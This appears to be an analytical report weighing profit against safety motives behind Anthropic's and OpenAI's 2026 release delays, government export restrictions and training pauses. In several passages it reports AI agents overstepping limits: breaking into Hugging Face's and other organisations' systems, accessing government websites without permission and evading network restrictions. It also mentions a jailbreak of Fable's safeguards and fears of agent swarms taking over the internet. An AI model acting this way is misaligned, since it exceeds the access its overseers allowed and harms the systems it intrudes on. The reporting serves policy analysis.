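If a general release would have raised sales by 10% during those weeks, Anthropic gave up $800 million in sales. The figure is $400 million at 5% and $2 billion at 25%. Counting from 1 March instead of 7 April raises the 10% estimate to about $1 billion.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic had enough compute to serve the extra demand. The percentage is also meant to exclude customers who would have switched from an older Claude model, and no public source gives the right figure. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. Customers move to new models quickly, but many of them were already paying Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue also more than doubled in the quarter when it held back its best model.

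Free usage and donations cost Anthropic at most $104 million, under 1% of that quarter's revenue. The actual cost was lower because the credits were valued at their selling price. The lost lead may have cost more. Amodei thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The value of a lead depends on how long customers stay after a rival catches up, and none of the three big American sellers has kept first place for long.

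### Why a head start helps defenders

To exploit a newly found software flaw, an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a fix, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues model this race and ask when a lab should release a new AI model that speeds up both attackers and defenders.

The lab moves first. It can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders W weeks before attackers can get it. Its payoff is

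U = u − cW

where u is the defenders' welfare (the damage they suffer and their costs, counted as a negative number) and c is what each week of delay costs the lab. The lab picks the W that makes U largest.

Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it uses sets its chance of success. If a step succeeds with probability 0.25 each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the success rates in the paper, gives these average times:

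| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender publishes a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four. Users then need about nine more weeks to install the repair everywhere, and better AI doesn't shorten that wait in the model. Defenders therefore gain more from an AI lead over attackers than from an improvement that both sides share.

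The full calibration supports the same conclusion. As attackers and defenders upgraded together through five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. For Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start if there were two flaws to repair, or 12 weeks if there was one. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the capabilities, some head start was best in 95% of runs.

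Anthropic's partners had nine weeks between the announcement and the June release, plus the "several weeks" for which many had already used Mythos Preview. That is close to the shorter of the two figures. Fable's filters, which were meant to stop attackers from using the model's full abilities, may have extended the head start. Other events may have shortened it. Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, claims that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Constantin noted that by October Anthropic itself was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The theoretical model includes only one lab, so no competitor can end the head start in it.

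The exact number of weeks is unreliable. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues took estimates from five simulated security experts. All five were the same language model (GPT-5.1) playing different roles and reading the same evidence, so they could agree and still be wrong. The researchers also had no data on the losses from delay. They chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is the best policy, which partly builds in the result.

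The model's payoff already assumes that the lab values defenders' welfare. In Commey's notation, χ, the share of harm the lab internalises, is 1. With χ = 0.5, a lab would act as if the loss from each week of delay were twice as large, and would wait less. The model therefore explains why a lab that wanted to protect defenders might set up something like Project Glasswing, but not why Anthropic wanted to protect them.

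Part of that χ could come from the profit motive. Amazon and Google, two of the defenders, own large stakes in Anthropic, supply its compute and resell its models, so a serious attack on either would also hurt Anthropic.

### Profit-based explanations

A company could also restrict a release for reasons that have nothing to do with defenders. Five such explanations lead to different expectations:

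| Explanation | Price | Partners | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce serving capacity | high enough to ration use | those who will pay most | until new compute arrives |
| High prices to a few buyers | as much as buyers will bear | rich firms with urgent needs | until rivals have an equivalent |
| Publicity | unimportant | famous names | a few weeks around a launch or share sale |
| Liability | unimportant | users whom the firm can vet and bind by contract | until safeguards make misuse unlikely |
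| Protection against copying | unimportant | nobody who builds rival models | until copying would no longer matter |

Some evidence supports scarce capacity as a reason for the restricted release. Partners paid five times the price of Opus 4.8 ($5 and $25 per million tokens), which WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* described as the most capable model then on open sale. Heavy compute use could explain that higher price. Anthropic was also buying large amounts of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon from May onwards, and from May it signed further deals with SpaceXAI. The June release may have had to wait for some of this capacity. If so, Anthropic lost less than the estimate above, because it could not have served many more customers.

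However, capacity doesn't explain the restrictions that remained after June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens for the version the company launched in November, and Fable 5.2 costs the same. The two products share an underlying model, so they should need about the same compute, yet anyone can buy Fable while Mythos buyers have to pass a vetting process.

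Anthropic offered free usage of Mythos Preview before charging for it, and some of that usage went to open-source projects with little money. This makes it less likely that the price was an attempt to earn a lot from a few rich customers. To make up for $800 million in lost sales, the roughly 50 initial participants would have had to pay about $16 million each within nine weeks. Free access could still have been an investment if banks and software companies built their security work around Mythos and kept paying for it later. But a general release would have attracted many of the same customers with less vetting.

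Tech Trenches favors publicity as an explanation for the restricted release and lists warnings about AI that Anthropic or its leaders issued close to a product launch or a financing event. Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and announced the expansion of Project Glasswing the next day, a closer coincidence than any in the newsletter's account of Mythos. But Anthropic had so many launches and financing events in 2026 that a warning in almost any month would have been near one, and Tech Trenches concedes that it can't prove anyone timed the warnings. Anthropic also didn't fully control when the story broke, because a draft post about the model's dangers leaked before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

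The newsletter compares Mythos with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI called too dangerous to release in full in 2019 and then published in stages. Amodei led the research team behind GPT-2. The fears about GPT-2 were largely speculative at the time, whereas Mythos Preview had already found thousands of real flaws when Anthropic announced it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found evidence of the danger when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. Publicity could still have been a motive, since an accurate warning can also be good advertising. But Anthropic could have issued the same warning, received the same coverage and started selling the model two weeks later, so publicity is a better explanation for the famous partners than for the nine-week wait.

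A wish to limit liability is consistent with Anthropic's choice of partners and with how long the restriction lasted. Anthropic began general sales once it had filters against misuse, and it still vets customers who want fewer filters. By default it keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. In November it paused the release of newer models until their misuse filters improved, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These measures would reduce the damages Anthropic might have to pay, but a company that simply didn't want to help criminals would take them too.

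Amodei wrote that the delay let many companies secure their systems before cyber-capable models became widely available. Those models include ones made by competitors. Fear of lawsuits gives Anthropic little reason to protect companies against attacks carried out with a competitor's model, because it would not normally owe damages for them. Fear of regulation does give it a reason, since Anthropic expects an incident at a rival to bring rules that would bind the whole industry.

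Protection against copying is the weakest of the five. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, so a company worried about this would keep its best model away from other developers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own models. In June it offered the same class of model to anyone who would pay. Amodei also wrote in October that distillation was generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic.

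The long-run value account can explain the delay even if the risk was small. In October Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, and $800 million is 0.08% of that. If its directors believed that an immediate release added a one-in-1,250 chance of ruining the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban, waiting nine weeks was worth it to the shareholders. At half the valuation, the chance would have to be one in 625. Outsiders can't calculate how much the lost lead raises the required risk, but the lead would have to be worth many billions of dollars before profit stopped being a plausible reason to wait.

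## US government control of model releases in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the US government barred all foreigners from using it. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the White House's request. Neither firm wanted the restrictions, so the cases are better evidence of the government's objectives than of the firms'.

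### The executive order and NSPM-11

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, he gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides after classified tests of its cyber capabilities;
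2. give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. That draft gave the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), so the final 30 days look like a compromise.

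Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory license for releasing a model. But the clause limits only the order, so an agency can still use a power it has under another law, and the Commerce Department soon did.

On 5 June Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI used by the military and the intelligence agencies. It requires the agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly violated this policy, though an agency head can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lists the termination clause among the memorandum's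 main points. The memorandum concerns government purchases, so it gave officials no power over sales to the public.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick demanded that the company obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable or Mythos models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

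Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

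Mayer Brown accepts that the second risk has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using it against every foreigner. The firm also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export at all. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

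Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the remaining limits on 30 June after a review of its security concerns. On 1 July, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained them.

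### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), he said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

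The White House had asked for more than the executive order described. Under the order, a developer and the government choose partners together, rather than officials approving each customer. The framework did not exist yet, and the 30-day limit applies only to the period before partners receive the model, so a partners-only stage could last indefinitely.

OpenAI could legally have refused. The Tech Portal reported that it would have preferred a normal launch, but it agreed to cooperate. The Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models less than two weeks earlier and had not yet let any of them return. Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but the shutdown may have been enough to persuade it to cooperate.

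### What the restrictions cost

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | license order with criminal and civil penalties | request |
| Timing | three days after the public launch | before the public launch |
| Time without general sales | about 18 days | 13 days |
| Customers with access in the meantime | none for two weeks, then selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | about 20 companies, by press accounts |

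Neither company has published its losses. Anthropic took in an average of about $2.3 billion every 18 days in the second quarter. The shutdown cost it $115 million if Fable 5 would have raised sales by 5%, $230 million at 10%, and $575 million at 25%. By the same method, Anthropic's own nine-week delay of a Mythos-class model cost about $800 million at 10%, so the government probably cost Anthropic less revenue than the company's voluntary delay had.

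The shutdown may have done more damage per day, though, because customers had no warning. A company whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model could have lost a working product on a Friday evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". This is probably the number of people who could have used the model, since it had been out for only three days.

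A 13-day delay would cost OpenAI about $36 million for every $1 billion in extra annual sales from GPT-5.6, less whatever the preview customers paid. The delay also affected cybersecurity professionals and foreign partners, who OpenAI said could benefit from the model.

### Why the firms complied

Anthropic had almost no choice but to obey the order, because breaking it could have led to prosecution. A company that cared only about profit would have obeyed too. Anthropic also disabled the models for Americans, which Lutnick's letter did not require, but a single foreign user could have put the company in breach.

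OpenAI did have a choice, but its decision also fits the profit motive. Suppose it expected to lose two weeks of general sales if it agreed. If it refused, it might lose nothing, or the government might retaliate by stopping sales for ten weeks. Agreeing would then lose fewer sales on average if OpenAI put the chance of retaliation above 20%. A dispute with the government could also have frightened investors ahead of OpenAI's planned share sale.

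The firms' objections add little evidence about their motives. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability and warned against making this level of government control permanent. A company would object to an official choosing its buyers whether it wanted to sell to everyone or thought AI should be widely available.

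Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set a "transparent, fair, clear" process for using it. It complained that officials had given only verbal evidence of a way to bypass ("jailbreak") Fable's safeguards, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer. Clear rules would also make Anthropic's revenue more predictable, so a company seeking only to maximise profit might have made the same statement.

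### What the government wanted

Security concerns explain most of the government's actions. Officials worried that GPT-5.6 could help criminals and hostile states find software flaws, write malware and automate attacks. Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter to Anthropic, but Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak. Researchers had supposedly used it to access Fable's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits.

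The way Commerce restored access also fits a security aim. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet Commerce restored it first, for organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which makes sense if officials were worried about who was using the model. Within two weeks, officials had restricted two competing firms, one of which was on good terms with the Department of War.

However, the order to Anthropic was badly designed for security. Lutnick's wording barred legitimate foreign users, such as a bank in London, but not criminals in the US. Anthropic also claims that the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has published nothing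 to contradict its claim.

The government may have treated Anthropic so harshly because it wanted leverage over the company. It sent OpenAI a request but sent Anthropic an order with penalties, even though Anthropic had worked with it for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Department of War over military uses of Claude, and NSPM-11, with its threat to end contracts, came out a week before Lutnick's letter. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was also preparing to list its shares, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, so a sudden shutdown could do it great harm.

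Some of that difference may be due to timing. Officials could ask OpenAI to wait because it had not launched GPT-5.6, while Fable was already on sale when they learned of the jailbreak. They could still have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before ordering the company to do so. In the days after the order, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials to discuss specific security issues, which suggests they were negotiating about safeguards rather than military uses. Anthropic was also still in a legal battle with the government in late June, so if officials wanted the company to give in, they gave up their strongest leverage early.

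Leverage therefore more plausibly explains why the government chose a harsh method than why it acted at all. The customer's lawsuit could provide better evidence if it forces Commerce to disclose how it reached the decision, although a court may see no reason to continue the case now that the order is no longer in force.

Industrial advantage is the least convincing of the three explanations for the June restrictions. They hurt American firms in ways that a government seeking American dominance of the world market would have avoided. Trump did write of "global AI dominance" in the executive order, and a ban on foreigners would give American companies a better tool than their competitors abroad, but in practice American companies lost Fable too. Anthropic also lost its foreign sales of the model, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, which gives them a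 reason to buy elsewhere.

None of this proves that the government's objective was non-economic, because improving security can save as much money as it costs. If the shutdown cost $230 million and removed a 1% chance of an attack that would do $23 billion of damage, the expected savings would equal the cost. The government's willingness to impose that cost also doesn't show how highly it valued security, because Anthropic's shareholders and customers paid nearly all of it. A public subsidy of the same size would be stronger evidence.

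### From the secret framework to the September accord

The agencies finished the voluntary framework at about the time Trump had set. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described continuing doubts about what would count as a frontier model and whether participation would really be voluntary. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published it on 10 September.

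The secrecy gives some support to a narrower form of the industrial explanation. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. A big firm can prepare for tests it knows about, while a small one that hasn't seen them may have to delay its launch. Officials may not have intended this. They may simply have consulted the companies whose models worried them most.

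On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour, including controls to stop it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
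4. a committee of independent directors to oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and it creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for no common auditor and no single testing method. None of its four layers gives officials a say over when a company releases a model or who can buy it, so the companies conceded nothing on the question that divided Altman from the White House in June.

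Signing was probably less of a burden than another shutdown would have been. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the controls into law later might make sense, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A profit-seeking firm would have good reason to help write such standards before a legislature did. At the signing, Trump spoke about the race with China, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins". His remark was closer to industrial and strategic rivalry than to the cyber risks that officials had raised in June.

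In November the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. BIS (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule covers computing power rather than AI models, but like the Anthropic order, it treats access over a network as something that can require an export license. The law firm WilmerHale observes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS appears to be expanding its own authority, and that it had earlier backed the bill that would have granted this power.

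BIS used the same November rule to rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule had extended export controls to the trained parameters of some models, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The November rule does not prevent Commerce from writing to a single company again, as it did in June.

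The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal controls in place and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

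## Training pauses and cancelled releases in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work. No government had ordered them to, so these decisions are better evidence of the companies' objectives than the June restrictions. But most of the decisions affected the training of new models, and delaying training doesn't reduce a company's sales until months later, when the model would have been ready.

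### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's first pause was in reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped for two weeks any such training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the August pause probably delayed sales by a few weeks at most.

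In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and set no date for resuming. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases accessing government websites without permission. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to a different event. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The pause also covered evaluating the most capable models and running them with tools, but not OpenAI's less capable models.

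On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Press accounts differ on whether the company cancelled the release or postponed it. Reuters described the model as shelved, while the Associated Press described it as delayed.

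A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same decision about GPT-6.1. Businesses buy agents to do what they are told, and an agent that breaks into other people's systems while doing a task is a faulty product. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, which made withdrawing a product awkward. But AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, so it was a good time to look responsible.

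Anthropic also paused some AI training that summer. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Over the summer an open letter had called on the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, or "pacing the frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discussed the proposal in light of the Hugging Face breach. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm of agents could do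 catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown.

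Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training, and he argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, companies that seek only profit could agree to a slowdown.

### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and described the measures Anthropic had already taken on its own. Press reports often merged three of these measures. Johnson, for example, described the six-week delay to the start of pretraining as a delay to a model's public release.

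| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | pretraining of the next frontier model, moved from November to January | small-scale research and sales of current models | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety |
| Release pause | general release of new frontier models | sales of current models | when filters against misuse are good enough |
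| 14-day wait | use of a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | alignment, security and safety work | 14 days after the training of each such model |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the work included building tightly restricted computing clusters for Anthropic's most sensitive models, fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and moving technical staff to safety projects.

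The 14-day wait is a trial version of a rule that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every frontier company. The legally required wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic's version is voluntary, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

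Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, a fourth decision that received less attention. The company had less help from the model with research as a result. Unlike the other delays, this one would have been almost invisible to customers if Amodei had not mentioned it.

### How much the delays cost

The short-run profit account barely applies to the pretraining delay, because a model that Anthropic starts training in January instead of November would have earned little in the next quarter or two anyway. The loss comes later, if the model's release is also delayed.

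Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $780 million in sales. The loss would be about $390 million if the model raised sales by 5%, and about $1.9 billion at 25%. These figures are probably too low if revenue keeps growing, but too high if Anthropic uses the extra time to improve the model.

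The lost lead may be much shorter than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If commercial progress also slipped by only two or three days, the loss at 10% would be around $50 million. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that comparison holds only if the whole company falls behind by as much as the training run does.

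Under the same model, the 14-day wait could matter more than the more widely reported delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place for as long as AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

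Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). His complaint is about safety, but it also makes the wait weaker evidence of motive, since a company could take a small precaution whatever its aims.

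### What continued

Anthropic kept launching products throughout the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. Its research also sped up. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR finished in October, so its estimate doesn't show how much the November measures slowed the company.

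Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

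KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. All of the companies therefore had first-hand evidence of the danger, but they made different decisions about launches and training.

Product launches are a poor measure of caution. Google may have finished training the Gemini 4 models before Amodei wrote his first essay, and it could have slowed its next training run without telling anyone. Anthropic could likewise have delayed a later model while launching ones it had already trained.

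### Whether the pretraining delay happened

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay.

The best reply is Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. It stated that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the prospectus warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

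But a lawyer checking the prospectus would want to know whether Anthropic delayed the run, not whether the run could otherwise have started on time. If the chips or the data had also been late, the company would have lost little by waiting. The stated reasons also differ slightly. The prospectus cited protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), while Amodei's essay added alignment. Anthropic may have widened the purpose of the delay after October, or the prospectus may have mentioned only the reason investors would care about most.

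METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture all have evaluators embedded at Anthropic, who could settle some of this by comparing the training schedule with what the company did. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies have given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He still considers the commitment excellent.

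The 14-day wait will be harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the same experiment can improve both a model's safety and its capabilities. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't commit anyone to logging which jobs use a new model during the two weeks.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The delay would not count as a sacrifice of long-run profit if investors thought it had made the company more valuable, but one day's price change can't establish that they thought so.

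Economists test such claims with an event study, which estimates how much of a share's movement the news explains. They calculate an abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × Rₘ)

R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the whole market's. The constants a and b describe how the share normally moves with the market, and researchers usually estimate them from a hundred or more earlier trading days. With a long history, AR has to be about twice as large as the share's ordinary unexplained daily movement to pass the usual 5% test.

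Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, which gives six earlier closing prices and five daily returns. Estimating a and b uses up two of the five degrees of freedom. With three left, AR must be at least 3.2 times the ordinary movement to pass the test, and somewhat more once we allow for errors in a and b. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and fell below the $83 offer price the following week, so an ordinary movement of 6% a day is plausible. The threshold would then be about 19%, and a rise of 15.9% would fail the test even if nothing else had happened that day.

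According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the shares had reached $98.85 in early trading, so a little over half of the day's gain came later. That timing fits index funds buying near the close, but it also fits investors taking a few hours to read a long essay.

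The essay also contained other news that could move prices. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors who bought Anthropic because of this news were valuing Claude's abilities rather than the company's caution.

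The prospectus had also disclosed the pretraining delay before the shares first traded, so the offer price should already have reflected most of its effect. The new information on 30 November was the length of the delay, the 14-day wait and Amodei's plans for legislation.

A better study would use prices from the minutes just after Amodei published the essay and compare Anthropic with other companies that MSCI added on the same day. If index funds had pushed the price up temporarily, some of the rise should disappear over the next few days. Ideally the study would cover many delays at several listed companies, but in 2026 there were too few. Even if the rise proved reliable, the reason for it would remain unclear, because investors could like a delay that makes disaster less likely, a law that burdens smaller rivals, or simply the news that Anthropic's caution costs so little.

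### Disaster risk, regulation, reputation or mission

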